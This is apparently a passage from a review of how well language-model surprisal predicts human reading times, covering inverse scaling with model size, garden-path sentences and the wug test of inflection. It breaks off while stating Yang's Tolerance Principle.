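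A language model's average surprisal on a text is the sum of the uncertainty of the language itself, which no model can remove, and the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones, which shrinks as the model improves. If readers' expectations match the true probabilities, a better model is also closer to the reader, so it should in theory predict reading times better. But if readers' expectations differ from the true probabilities, a model can improve past the point where it resembles readers and then predict their reading times worse.

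Wilcox, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Quality Correlates with Psychometric Predictive Power in Multiple Languages*, tested the expected pattern on models trained on small and medium amounts of text. They trained 104 models from scratch, eight for each of 13 languages. The training sets ranged from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, and one more set contained all the Wikipedia text they had for the language. All the models had the same six-layer design, so only the training text differed. The researchers then measured how much each model's surprisal and contextual entropy improved predictions of gaze duration in the MECO corpus.

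Models with lower average surprisal predicted reading times better in 11 of the 13 languages, with correlations between average surprisal and reading-time fit of −0.78 to −0.98. The relationship was not significant in Finnish or German. The models trained on 1 million tokens usually did not improve the predictions. Each correlation rests on only eight models, but such consistent results across languages are unlikely to be due to chance. Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues had found no such relationship in Japanese in 2021.

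### Where the trend reverses

The contrary evidence came from larger pretrained models. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler, and separately Cory Shain and colleagues, found that the more powerful of these models fitted English reading times worse. Oh, Yue and Schuler confirmed this in four model families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia) on all four of the main English corpora. Within a family, the smaller versions generally predicted reading times better, a pattern called inverse scaling.

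Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times*, used checkpoints from the Pythia models to find the turning point. The fit was best after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, plotted fit against next-word accuracy for many such checkpoints. The points form a single curve that rises and then falls, both for self-paced reading in Natural Stories and for eye-tracking in Dundee. The early studies had tested models on the rising side, and the later ones had tested models on the falling side.

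Model size matters mainly later in training. Oh, Yue and Schuler found that Pythia models of different sizes assigned nearly the same surprisals up to step 1,000. From step 2,000, the larger models assigned lower surprisals than the smaller ones, and their fit to reading times declined faster. Oh, Zhu and Schuler found that larger models fit reading times worse even among three networks with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, all trained on about 21 billion tokens.

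| Models | Training text (tokens) | Relation to reading times |
|---|---|---|
| Wilcox, Meister and colleagues' 104 models | 1 million to 1 billion or more | Better models fit better in 11 of 13 languages |
| Pythia, early in training | Up to about 2 billion | Fit improves with training |
| Pythia, later in training | 2 billion to 300 billion | Fit declines, fastest in large models |
| Oh, Zhu and Schuler's three models | About 21 billion | Larger models fit worse |

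For English, then, a model trained on little text should be on the rising side of the curve. This should hold even for a Strict BabyLM model, which can approach 2 billion training tokens only by repeating the same text, and so has had much less opportunity to learn about rare words.

### Rare words

Oh, Yue and Schuler sorted the words of each corpus into five equal groups by frequency and measured the reading-time prediction error in each group. In all four corpora, the smaller models' advantage was greatest for the rarest fifth of the words. Larger models assigned much lower surprisal to these words, so the regressions predicted reading times that were too short.

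Oh and Linzen give the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo." A model trained on enough text can predict the last word, while many readers have never learned it or have forgotten it. Suppose that a fully predictable word takes 220 milliseconds to read, each bit of surprisal adds 3, and a reader who does not know the answer spends 265 milliseconds on "Tupelo". A small model that has not learned the fact assigns the word 14 bits of surprisal, so the predicted time is 262 milliseconds. A larger model that has learned it assigns 4 bits, so the predicted time is 232 milliseconds, which is 33 too short.

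The error can spread to common words. The larger model's surprisals are lower overall, so the regression compensates by assigning more time to each bit, say 4 milliseconds instead of 3. This raises the prediction for "Tupelo" only to 236 milliseconds. If both models give a common word 5 bits, its predicted time also rises, from 235 milliseconds to 240. Oh, Yue and Schuler found that predictions were too long for the more frequent words and thought the regression weights were the likely cause.

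In the first 256 training steps, Pythia models of all sizes mainly learn to predict frequent tokens. They then begin to learn rarer ones, which improves their fit to reading times until about step 1,000, mostly on rare words. After that, learning more about rare tokens worsens the fit. Learning about rare words therefore harms the fit only when the model has learned more about them than readers know.

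To learn how larger models predict rare words so well, Oh, Yue and Schuler limited the fully trained Pythia models to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens of context. Surprisal for the rarest words rose as the context shrank, and more so in the larger models. The larger models evidently make more use of distant text. They also make stronger connections between nearby words.

Oh and Linzen attribute the mismatch to two kinds of memory. Large models retain far more from training than a person retains from a lifetime of reading, and they have near-perfect access to the earlier words of a text. When a passage repeats, a transformer can give the repeated words probabilities close to 1. People rereading a passage speed up much less than they would if they remembered it word for word.

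Oh and Linzen also cite work by Iza Škrjanec and Vera Demberg on readers with expert knowledge. Some training on biology and physics textbooks made language models better at predicting how experts read such texts, but too much made the predictions worse. This fits the idea that the model that best predicts reading has about as much knowledge as the reader. But Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary, because the main reading corpora do not record what each participant knew. They propose timing people as they read a fact and also asking them whether they know it.

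### Leaked text

A large model may also find rare words predictable because it saw the test passages during training. Wilcox, Meister and colleagues tested this possibility by adding half or all of the MECO passages to their models' training text. The average gain in log-likelihood per word was 0.0183 with none of the passages, 0.0172 with half and 0.0176 with all of them. The differences were not significant, but these models were much weaker than the ones that show inverse scaling.

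Oh, Zhu and Schuler tested the idea on a larger scale. They found little overlap between five English reading corpora and two training sets, Pythia's and an open reconstruction of GPT-2's. Only the Provo Corpus had passages that appeared in full in both training sets, and most of the heavily overlapping passages occurred fewer than ten times among billions of tokens.

They then divided Pythia's training text into 143 chunks and found 18 that shared no sequence of more than 11 tokens with any passage in the reading corpora. They used ten of these chunks to train the three models described above. The larger models still predicted reading times worse on all five corpora. This is strong evidence against leakage as the cause, although the search could not detect paraphrases of the passages.

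When Oh, Zhu and Schuler trained the models further on the reading passages, the larger models learned the passages faster and their fit to reading times worsened more. Any leakage of the passages into the original training data would therefore exaggerate inverse scaling.

### Statistics of single words and word pairs

Readers may also use less of the context than a good language model does. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose that reading times for the words in ordinary text depend mainly on simple n-gram statistics. An n-gram is a sequence of n words. A unigram model uses only the frequency of each word, a bigram model also uses the preceding word, and a trigram model uses the two preceding words. If "contains" occurs 1,000 times in a text collection and "contains the" occurs 250 times, the bigram probability of "the"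 after "contains" is 0.25, which is a surprisal of 2 bits.

Michaelov and Levy's argument starts from the speed of reading. The eyes usually stay on a word for less than 250 milliseconds, and the brain needs at least 110 of those to prepare the next eye movement. They calculate that a reader must begin preparing to leave a word within about 450 milliseconds of first looking at the previous word. Recordings of brain activity suggest that the brain is still activating the previous word's meaning at that point. The reader has therefore had little time to build a full interpretation of the sentence, but may already have recognised the last word or two.

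In their first experiment, they counted n-grams in six collections of text containing from billions to trillions of tokens and compared the resulting surprisals with average reading times for 2,449 words of the Provo Corpus. Unigram and bigram surprisal correlated most strongly with reading times, and each longer n-gram did worse. Inverse scaling would mean that the correlations fall as the collections grow. This tended to happen for longer n-grams, but not for unigrams and bigrams.

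In the second experiment, they followed ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. Earlier work had shown that language models first learn word frequencies, then word pairs, then longer patterns. In almost all cases, a model's surprisal correlated most strongly with reading times when it most resembled n-gram surprisal. The closest match was with bigrams for gaze duration and go-past duration, and with trigrams for first fixation and total fixation time.

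This agrees with the earlier *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2022), which found that models predicted reading behaviour better when they had access to less of the preceding text. It also overlaps with the rare-word explanation, because a bigram model uses only the preceding word, "of", and so cannot use "Elvis Presley" to predict "Tupelo".

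Michaelov and Levy compared models by their plain correlation with reading times. Unigram surprisal measures word frequency, so its success partly repeats the old finding that people read common words quickly. Inverse scaling, by contrast, appears in how much surprisal improves predictions over a baseline that already includes frequency. The matching peaks also do not establish a causal link, because other properties of the models change during the same stage of training. Michaelov and Levy do not claim that n-grams explain all reading. Long-distance connections matter too, especially in sentences that researchers design to be difficult.

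### Confidence and temperature

A model might fit reading times badly because it gives its top predictions too much probability. Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg (2023) tested this with GPT-2 models of four sizes in *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times*. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores for possible next tokens by a number T before turning them into probabilities. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even but keeps the tokens in the same order.

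The effect of the temperature T on a word's surprisal depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the alternatives. Suppose the next word has a probability of 0.8 in two contexts, which is a surprisal of 0.32 bits. In the first context, a single other word has the remaining 0.2, and in the second, four other words have 0.05 each. Setting T to 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the surprisal to 0.58 bits in the first context and 1 bit in the second.

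| Alternatives | Surprisal at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 | Surprisal at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word with 0.2 | 0.32 bits | 0.67 | 0.58 bits |
| Four words with 0.05 each | 0.32 bits | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |

Liu and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 10 on the Natural Stories, Dundee and Brown corpora. Higher temperatures improved the fit in all 12 combinations of model and corpus, and temperatures of 2.5 to 3.25 worked best. The gain in log-likelihood rose by 60% to 89% on Natural Stories, 23% to 43% on Dundee and 14% to 24% on Brown. The larger models benefited more, which narrowed the gap between sizes, but the smaller models still fitted best.

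The models' confidence is too high for predicting reading times, but it is about right for predicting text. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-2 models are generally well calibrated, meaning that tokens they consider 30% likely turn out to be correct about 30% of the time. The larger models are better calibrated than the smaller ones. The temperatures that worked best for predicting reading times made calibration worse. For the smallest GPT-2 on Dundee, one measure of calibration error rose from 1.6% to 28.7%.

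The improvement may also have a more mechanical source, since it came chiefly from words that the tokenizer had split into several pieces. A higher temperature usually raises the surprisal of a predictable piece, and a word made of three pieces can get this increase three times. Part of the better fit could therefore come from the number of pieces, which tends to be higher in long and rare words. Liu and colleagues raise the same doubt in their title, where they ask whether temperature scaling works for the "right reasons".

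### A check on Chinese

Most of the evidence for inverse scaling comes from English. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues tested whether it also occurs in Chinese. They trained five models of 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same 30 billion tokens and saved 40 checkpoints of each. They compared the models with three eye-tracking corpora: GECO-CN, in which 30 people read a detective novel; HKP, in which 98 people read news reports; and MECO, in which 39 people read encyclopedia-style passages.

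Chinese has no spaces between words, so the words marked in a reading corpus do not always match a model's tokens. Zhu and colleagues split the text wherever a word boundary and a token boundary coincided, then calculated a surprisal and a reading time for each segment. Two earlier studies had found that surprisal did little or nothing to predict Chinese reading times. One of them had used small datasets and models not trained mainly on Chinese. In the new study, surprisal improved reading-time predictions for every corpus, model size and checkpoint.

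The effect of model size depended on the corpus. The table gives the total gain in log-likelihood for total fixation time, averaged over the later checkpoints. A corpus with more readings has larger totals, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Corpus | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN (novel) | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| HKP (news) | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
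| MECO (encyclopedia style) | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models did better on the novel. On the news reports, a medium-sized model was best, and on MECO the largest model was much worse than the smallest. The turning point also varied between datasets. On HKP, the largest model's fit to total fixation time was best after about 2.5 billion tokens, close to the figure for English. On MECO, it was best after only about 170 million tokens, and the gain then fell by 85%. The turning point therefore doesn't always come at around two billion tokens, and a network with many parameters might pass it within a BabyLM budget on some reading data.

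The effect of model size also depends on the measure of reading time. On HKP, the gain for first fixations was 42% lower with the largest model than with the smallest, while the gain for total fixation time was slightly higher. De Varda and Marelli (2023), in *Scaling in Cognitive Modelling*, found a similar pattern in ten languages, using four models with 564 million to 4.5 billion parameters. Larger models predicted early measures worse but late measures, which include rereading, better. On MECO, however, the fit to all three measures fell by about two-thirds or more.

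Zhu and colleagues also tested the n-gram explanation, using both the gain and the plain correlation. On HKP and MECO, checkpoints after the peak fitted reading times worse as their surprisals became less like trigram surprisals. This did not hold consistently on GECO-CN. The largest model moved away from trigrams by the same amount on GECO-CN, a novel, as on HKP, a set of news reports, but it lost only 1% to 3% of its peak gain on GECO-CN and 24% to 41% on HKP. Moving away from n-grams is therefore not enough to damage the fit.

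GECO-CN is the only one of the three corpora whose text is a story, so genre is a possible explanation. But Oh, Zhu and Schuler did find inverse scaling in the original GECO corpus, which records English readers of a detective novel, with models trained on a comparable amount of text. Genre would therefore have to combine with something else, perhaps the writing system or the way the researchers divided the text. The n-gram model adds uncertainty, because its counts came from Chinese Wikipedia, which resembles the MECO texts more than it resembles a novel.

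### A model with a fading memory

The explanations so far apply to models trained on billions of tokens. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, found a similar split between language learning and reading-time prediction in models with only 13.7 million parameters and 10 or 100 million words of BabyLM training text.

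People forget the exact wording of a sentence within moments, and some cognitive scientists have argued that this helps children learn, because it forces them to look for patterns instead of storing strings of words. A transformer has no such limit. For each token, it calculates how strongly to draw on every earlier token in its window, however far back it is. Thamma and Heilbron multiplied these strengths by a retention factor that shrinks with distance:

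retention = 1, for a distance d smaller than E

retention = 1 − ((d − E + 1) ÷ (n − E))^(1 ÷ 2.718α), for longer distances

Here n is the length of the window in tokens, E is the number of recent tokens that the model retains perfectly, and α sets the speed of forgetting. In the main setting, E is 10 tokens, or about seven words, and α is 2. With a 256-token window, retention is 1 for a token 9 places back, about 0.64 at 10 places, 0.44 at 20 and 0.17 at 100.

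They trained ten pairs of models. The models in each pair started from the same random weights and saw the training text in the same order, but only one had the fading memory. Without the buffer, forgetting made the models worse at predicting text, and their writing contained many spelling errors. With the buffer, the models predicted text slightly better than the ordinary ones. Their BLiMP scores were also higher, by 1.04 percentage points with 10 million words of training text and by 2.30 with 100 million. The gains were largest for local relationships, such as agreement between a subject and its verb.

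The same models predicted reading times worse. On Natural Stories, the total gain in log-likelihood was lower by 176 with the smaller training set and by 98 with the larger one. On Dundee, it was lower by 17 and 18, respectively. All four differences were statistically significant, and a different set of baseline predictors gave equivalent results.

Too much training text cannot explain this, because the effect appeared after 10 million words of training. The rare-word explanation also fits poorly. Predictions worsened mainly on rare words, as that explanation requires, but the predicted reading times for those words were not systematically too short. Thamma and Heilbron conclude that better language models can predict reading times worse for more than one reason.

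The result seems to conflict with Kuribayashi and colleagues' finding that limited context helps, but the two forms of forgetting are different. Thamma and Heilbron built forgetting into training, so it changed what the models learned, and they did not adjust it to fit reading data. Other researchers have improved the fit with a bias towards recent words, either by tuning the bias to reading times or by letting different parts of the network forget at different rates.

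The effect is also a modest exception at this scale, where models trained on 100 million words still fitted reading times better than those trained on 10 million, especially on Dundee. The improvement in text prediction was about as large as the difference between two training runs with different random seeds, and was detectable only with the paired design.

### Tuning models towards readers

Kiegeland and colleagues adjusted pretrained GPT-2 models of three sizes to predict reading times, then measured how this affected the models' language ability.

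At each training step, a regression predicted gaze duration from word length, word frequency and the model's surprisals. The program then changed the model's weights to reduce the squared error of these predictions. Kiegeland and colleagues ran this for 5,000 steps on the Dundee, Provo and ZuCo corpora and tested each tuned model on unseen data from all three. In some runs they added a penalty for moving far from the original model's probabilities.

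The best gain in log-likelihood during tuning was between 2% and 81% higher than the starting value. Improvements were generally larger when the training and test data came from the same corpus. When they came from different corpora, the improvement was sometimes very small, especially on Provo, where the test set had only about 1,100 words. These percentages somewhat overstate the improvement because each is based on the model's highest value on the test data.

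As the fit to reading times improved, perplexity rose, so the models became worse at predicting text. BLiMP accuracy generally fell slightly, and the models' writing became more repetitive in most cases. The penalty for moving away from the original model reduced these losses, but it also reduced the improvement in fit. Earlier studies compared models that differed in size or training text, so they could show only that fit to reading times and language ability often diverge. This experiment changed the fit directly, and language ability declined.

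What the tuned models learned about readers is less clear. During tuning, the regression's weight on surprisal tended to increase while its weight on word length fell. The network may have begun to encode some of the effect of word length in its probabilities, which would improve the prediction without bringing those probabilities closer to human expectations.

A large model may contain predictions that are closer to human readers' than the ones it outputs. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) found that the inner layers of larger models predict reading behaviour better than the surprisals from the final layer suggest. They also discuss earlier work in which smaller models did better at predicting reading behaviour and larger ones did better at predicting recordings of brain activity. Inverse scaling may therefore hold for a network's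 final probabilities but not for everything the network computes.

### What a good fit says about a small model

When a BabyLM model predicts reading times better than a model with 70 billion parameters, the reason may simply be that "Tupelo" is as hard for it to predict as it was for the readers. The result doesn't show that the model has learned more about language. This kind of ignorance is useful to a psychologist who wants a stand-in for an ordinary reader, and it is partly why Wilcox, Hu and colleagues recommend models with fewer parameters and less training text for such studies. But the same model would also give low probabilities to many words that adult readers know well.

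When two small models are both below the turning point, the one with the higher reading-time score has probably learned more, because learning to predict rare words still improves the fit. But the score alone is weak evidence. Counts of words and word pairs also correlate with reading times, although they contain no grammar beyond adjacent words, and the models with a fading memory learned more grammar while their reading scores fell. A model can therefore score high with poor grammar, and a drop in the score after a change in training does not mean that the model has learned less.

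Reporting two more figures would make the scores easier to interpret. Perplexity on the reading passages, measured per word so that models with different tokenizers can be compared, would show whether models that fit reading times better also predict the text better. Separate errors for rare and common words, as Oh, Yue and Schuler reported, would show whether a model gives rare words too much surprisal or too little. Too much would suggest that the model needs to learn more to match adult readers, and too little would suggest that it already predicts rare words better than they do.

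## Surprisal and sentences that mislead the reader

In ordinary prose, each bit of surprisal adds only a few milliseconds to a word's reading time, but some grammatical sentences delay readers by hundreds of milliseconds at a single point. Under surprisal theory, reading time is proportional to surprisal, so the same rate per bit should account for these delays. When language models supply the probabilities, the predicted delays are usually far too small.

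### A garden-path sentence

Garden-path sentences initially lead the reader towards the wrong grammatical structure. In "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm," most readers take "fed" as the main verb and think the girl is feeding the lamb, but then "remained" does not fit. The sentence means that the girl who was fed the lamb stayed relatively calm. Adding "who was" before "fed" removes the ambiguity.

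The garden-path effect is the extra time readers spend on "remained" and the next words in the ambiguous version. Both versions have the same words at that point, so word length and frequency cannot explain the difference.

Garden-path sentences test surprisal theory more strictly than ordinary prose does. In a reading corpus, the regression fits the number of milliseconds per bit to the data, so a model does well if its surprisals merely rise and fall with reading times. For garden-path sentences, that rate has already been estimated from ordinary sentences. The theory therefore predicts a delay of a particular size, and that prediction can be wrong.

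### From bits to milliseconds

The usual method comes from van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*:

1. Time people as they read ordinary sentences, and use a regression to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds.
2. Calculate the model's surprisal at the disambiguating word in the ambiguous sentence and in the control.
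3. Multiply the difference by the milliseconds per bit.
4. Compare the result with the delay that readers showed.

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, give a simplified calculation for sentences like the one about the girl. GPT-2 assigns about 4 more bits of surprisal to the disambiguating word and the two after it than in the control. Each bit adds about 2 milliseconds in ordinary sentences, so the predicted delay is 8 milliseconds. Readers took over 300 milliseconds longer. Predicting that delay at the same rate would require a difference of 150 bits, so the words would have to be 2¹⁵⁰ times less probable than in the control.

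Van Schijndel and Linzen used LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time. They tested three kinds of garden-path sentence on data from groups of 73 and 224 readers. Surprisal correctly predicted a delay but greatly underestimated its length. They concluded that readers also reanalyse the sentence, going back to build a new structure for it. The study had too few readers to establish which kind of sentence was hardest.

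Wilcox, Vani and Levy found the same shortfall in *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans* (2021), using a task in which people choose each next word of a sentence from two options. To fall within the range of the human results in 90% of the tests, the predictions would have to be 4 times as large for GPT-2, 11 times for a model with explicit syntax and 23 times for an LSTM. They considered these gaps a challenge to an explanation based on prediction alone, but not enough to rule it out.

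### The benchmark with 2,000 readers

In *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with 2,000 people in a self-paced reading experiment. Each person read 40 ordinary sentences and 52 test sentences of several kinds. Between 220 and 440 people read each test item, enough to measure the delay for individual sentences.

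The surprisals came from the smallest GPT-2 and from an LSTM trained on about 80 million words of Wikipedia, few enough to fit within the Strict limit of the BabyLM Challenge.

Five of the benchmark's seven constructions clearly delayed readers on the word after the critical one, where most of the effects were largest.

| Construction | Example, with any disambiguating words in brackets | Observed delay |
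|---|---|---|
| Main verb or reduced relative clause | The girl (who was) fed the lamb remained calm | 202 ms |
| Verb with or without an object | When the girl attacked(,) the lamb remained calm | 150 ms |
| Object or new clause | The girl found (that) the lamb remained calm | 64 ms |
| Agreement error | The doctors stops working | 57 ms |
| Clause describing the more distant noun | The executive of the assistants who decides | 27 ms |

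For the first construction, the LSTM's surprisals predicted a delay of 6.6 milliseconds and GPT-2's predicted 7.1, but the observed delay was about 30 times as long. The observed delay was about 10 times the predicted one for "found", 7 times for the agreement error and 5 times for the last construction.

A wrong estimate of the milliseconds per bit cannot explain these results, because it would make every prediction too small by the same factor. The models also failed to rank the three garden-path constructions, because their predictions for all three were about equal. Within a construction, surprisal explained at most about half of the reliable differences between sentences.

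Agreement errors such as "The doctors stops" delayed readers much less than "fed the lamb remained", even though a sentence with an agreement error has no correct structure to find. Huang and colleagues suggest that readers may have treated the error as a typo or a lapse in their own memory, and so did not reanalyse the sentence.

Many readers still misinterpreted the garden-path sentences despite the long delays in reading them. They correctly answered 44% of questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?" for the first construction, compared with an average of 91% for ordinary sentences.

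Huang and colleagues leave two explanations open. Readers may do something besides predicting words, such as reanalysis, or their predictions may differ substantially from those of language models. Both could be true.

### Models that consider fewer structures

Models could differ from readers in how many possible sentence structures they can consider at once. A person who reads "The girl fed the lamb" may keep only the most likely structure, while a language model may in effect average over many.

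As an invented example, suppose a model gives the feeding interpretation a probability of 99% and the correct one 1%. "Remained" has a probability of 1/10,000 under the first and 1/10 under the second. Averaged over both, its probability is about 0.0011, which is a surprisal of 9.8 bits. If the model drops the correct interpretation, the surprisal rises to 13.3 bits. In the control sentence it is 3.3 bits, so dropping the correct interpretation raises the difference between the two sentences from 6.5 bits to 10. At 2 milliseconds per bit, the predicted delay rises from 13 to 20 milliseconds.

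Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested this idea with recurrent neural network grammars, models that predict the next word and build a syntactic tree at the same time. They trained 20 of them, half on the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus and half on a 42-million-word corpus. A separate parser had already marked the structure of every sentence, so these models received more grammatical information than plain text contains. The researchers then varied the maximum number of trees that a model could keep, from 1 to 1,000.

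Predicted delays were longest when the models kept between 2 and 10 trees. When they kept only one, it was often so poor that "remained" was as surprising in the control as in the ambiguous sentence. The researchers also calculated surprisal using only the trees that fit the wrong interpretation, which should give the largest possible effect. Even then, the predicted delays were far too short for all three garden-path constructions. Keeping fewer interpretations therefore does not make the predicted delays match readers' actual delays, at least in models of this kind.

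Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen gave more weight to syntax in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) by separating the predictability of a word's grammatical role from that of the word itself. According to Huang and colleagues, the predicted delays were then closer to the human ones but still much smaller.

*Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) replaced surprisal with a measure of how much a new word changes the probabilities of the possible sentence structures. "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table" have the same structure, so the last word changes these probabilities little in either sentence, although "table" is much more surprising than "cat".

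Their measure was the only one they tested that ranked the three garden-path constructions by difficulty in the same order as human readers. It still underestimated the delays, and it was no better than other measures at predicting which sentences within a construction were hardest. The correct ranking also depended on the choice of grammar and formula, and early tests with some alternatives often failed to produce it, which makes it weaker evidence for the measure.

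### Reading on and looking back

Self-paced reading measures everything a reader does with a word by a single key press. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) separated these processes by tracking the eyes of 368 people as they read the same sentences. They compared the results with predictions from 409 sets of surprisals, including some from models with limited memory or explicit syntax.

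The table shows averages over the three garden-path constructions at the disambiguating word.

| Measure | Observed effect | Closest prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the word when the eyes then move forward | 17 ms longer | 12 ms |
| Rate of jumping back to earlier words | 92% higher | 8% |
| Time before moving past the word, when the eyes jump back | 313 ms longer | 29 ms |

Surprisal therefore roughly predicts the delay when readers keep going, but not how often they look back or how long they reread. On the next word, the observed rereading effect was 584 milliseconds, while the largest predicted effect was again 29 milliseconds. Larger models and models trained on more text predicted smaller garden-path effects, which matches the inverse scaling found with ordinary prose.

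Assuming a linear relationship between surprisal and reading time does not explain the shortfall. Timkey, Huang and colleagues compared words with similar GPT-2 surprisals, between 12 and 15 bits. When readers looked back, they took 802 milliseconds on average to get past the following word in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden-path sentences. No curve that depends only on GPT-2's surprisal can fit both averages.

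This is the best evidence for reanalysis, because the unexplained time is concentrated where readers go back. The agreement on forward reading is less certain. The observed 17 milliseconds could plausibly be anything from 6 to 27. For sentences like the one about the girl, the effect on the next word was also three times what GPT-2 predicted.

### Probabilities that do fit

In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) asked whether any language model could match readers' delays through surprisal alone. Like Kiegeland and colleagues, they tuned GPT-2 models of three sizes to reading times, but they used the garden-path sentences from the benchmark. They tested each model on sentences whose ambiguous verbs and critical-region words were different from those it was tuned on.

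The table shows how much of the human delay on the word after the disambiguating one the smallest GPT-2 predicted.

| Construction | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| "fed the lamb remained" | 7% | 73% |
| "attacked the lamb remained" | 15% | 73% |
| "found the lamb remained" | 19% | 83% |

The tuned models also predicted reading times for three collections of ordinary text better than before. They became worse at predicting the text itself, as Kiegeland and colleagues' models did. The smallest model's perplexity on Natural Stories rose from 53 to 80, and its BLiMP accuracy fell from 82% to 80%. A model tuned on only one of the constructions also predicted longer delays for the other two, so it had learned more than a list of difficult phrases.

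If this method could reproduce any reading delay, its success would be meaningless. Yoshida and colleagues therefore tested it on clauses such as "the reporter that the senator attacked", where many researchers think the difficulty comes from memory, not prediction. The best model captured only 22% of the delay at the verb, and in most cases the tuning made predictions for ordinary text worse. The method therefore has limits, though this test covers only one construction.

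The result shows that a probability distribution with roughly the right delays exists, but not that readers have this distribution in their heads. The models learned it from the reading times they were supposed to explain. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that surprisal theory could become impossible to refute if researchers may train the model however they like. They suggest one restriction, which is to train the model on only as much text as a person encounters.

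Under that restriction, the evidence is against the strong form of the theory. Neither the LSTM trained on 80 million words nor the BabyLM-trained grammars, which also had help from a parser, predicted delays close to those of human readers.

The tuned models have also not yet been tested on the eye-tracking results. Yoshida and colleagues used self-paced reading, where readers cannot look back. If tuning makes "remained" surprising enough to account for the time spent rereading, the tuned models will probably predict too long a delay for readers who move on without rereading, because untuned models already predict that delay about right.

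### What the BabyLM reading score cannot reveal

The BabyLM reading score is a single figure for all the words in 205 sentences. Huang and colleagues point out that difficult constructions are rare in natural text, so errors on them barely affect a model's overall fit.

For example, suppose one word in 2,000 takes 200 milliseconds longer than a model predicts. The squared error is 40,000, which adds 20 to the average over all words. If reading times have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, their variance is 10,000, so a model that predicted this word perfectly would explain only 0.2 percentage points more of the variance. Chance can move a BabyLM reading score by more than a point.

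A model with a higher reading score can still have larger errors on garden-path sentences. In the experiment with BabyLM-trained grammars, the fit to ordinary sentences improved as the models kept more trees, levelling off at about 25. The predicted garden-path delays were largest with 2 to 10 trees, so picking the model with the best reading score would have given less human-like delays.

The BabyLM organisers could address this by scoring garden-path sentences separately. The 2024 benchmark is public and includes both ordinary and garden-path sentences, so they could estimate the milliseconds of reading time per bit of surprisal for each model and report what share of the human delay it predicts for each construction. Every entry would probably score low, but the scores would show whether training changes that improve the fit to ordinary reading also improve predictions for garden-path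 sentences.

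## Inflecting invented verbs

Inflection changes the form of a word to fit its grammatical role, as when "walk" becomes "walked". A model that gives "walked" a high probability after "yesterday they" may have learned how English forms the past tense, or "walked" may have appeared thousands of times in its training data. Asking for the past tense of an invented verb separates these two possibilities.

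### The wug test

Jean Berko introduced this method in 1958 in an experiment with children aged four to seven. She showed each child a drawing of a bird-like creature called a wug, then showed two of them and asked the child to complete a sentence beginning "There are two". No child had heard the word before, so a child who answered "wugs" must have worked out the plural from other words. Berko tested verbs the same way, with a picture of a man who knew how to "rick" and had done it yesterday.

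The table gives the share of children who produced the expected form, for some real words and some invented ones.

| Word | Expected form | Children who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| glass (real) | glasses | 91% |
| tass | tasses | 36% |
| wug | wugs | 91% |
| melt (real) | melted | 73% |
| mott | motted | 33% |
| rick | ricked | 73% |

Nearly all the children could say "glasses", but only about a third could form "tasses", the plural of an invented word that takes the same ending. A test using only real words would have suggested that nearly all of them knew the rule, when most could not yet apply it to a new word.

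Adults did not always agree on the answers. For "gling", most children who answered said "glinged", while many of the adults Berko tested said "glang" or "glung", following the pattern of "sing" and "ring".

The word "wug" is no longer a fair test for a language model trained on web pages, because many pages describe the experiment that used it. Researchers instead invent new words for each study.

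### The past-tense debate

Children learning English often say "goed" or "falled", sometimes after a period of using "went" correctly. The traditional explanation is that they have discovered a rule and apply it too widely.

David Rumelhart and James McClelland challenged this in 1986 with a small neural network that converted the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense without any explicit rules. They trained it on 10 very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. The network then started making errors like the children's and gradually recovered with further training.

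Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the errors appeared because the researchers had suddenly flooded the network with regular verbs, which does not happen to children. The network also gave bizarre answers to some new verbs, such as "membled" for "mail". Because its only input was sound, it could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses. Pinker and Prince argued that people store irregular forms in memory and apply a rule to everything else.

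The linguist Charles Yang later proposed a formula for when a learner should adopt a rule. Fusco, Piccini Bianchessi and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Units as Tokens*, describe this Tolerance Principle. If a rule could apply to N words, a learner adopts it only if

number of exceptions ≤ N ÷ ln N

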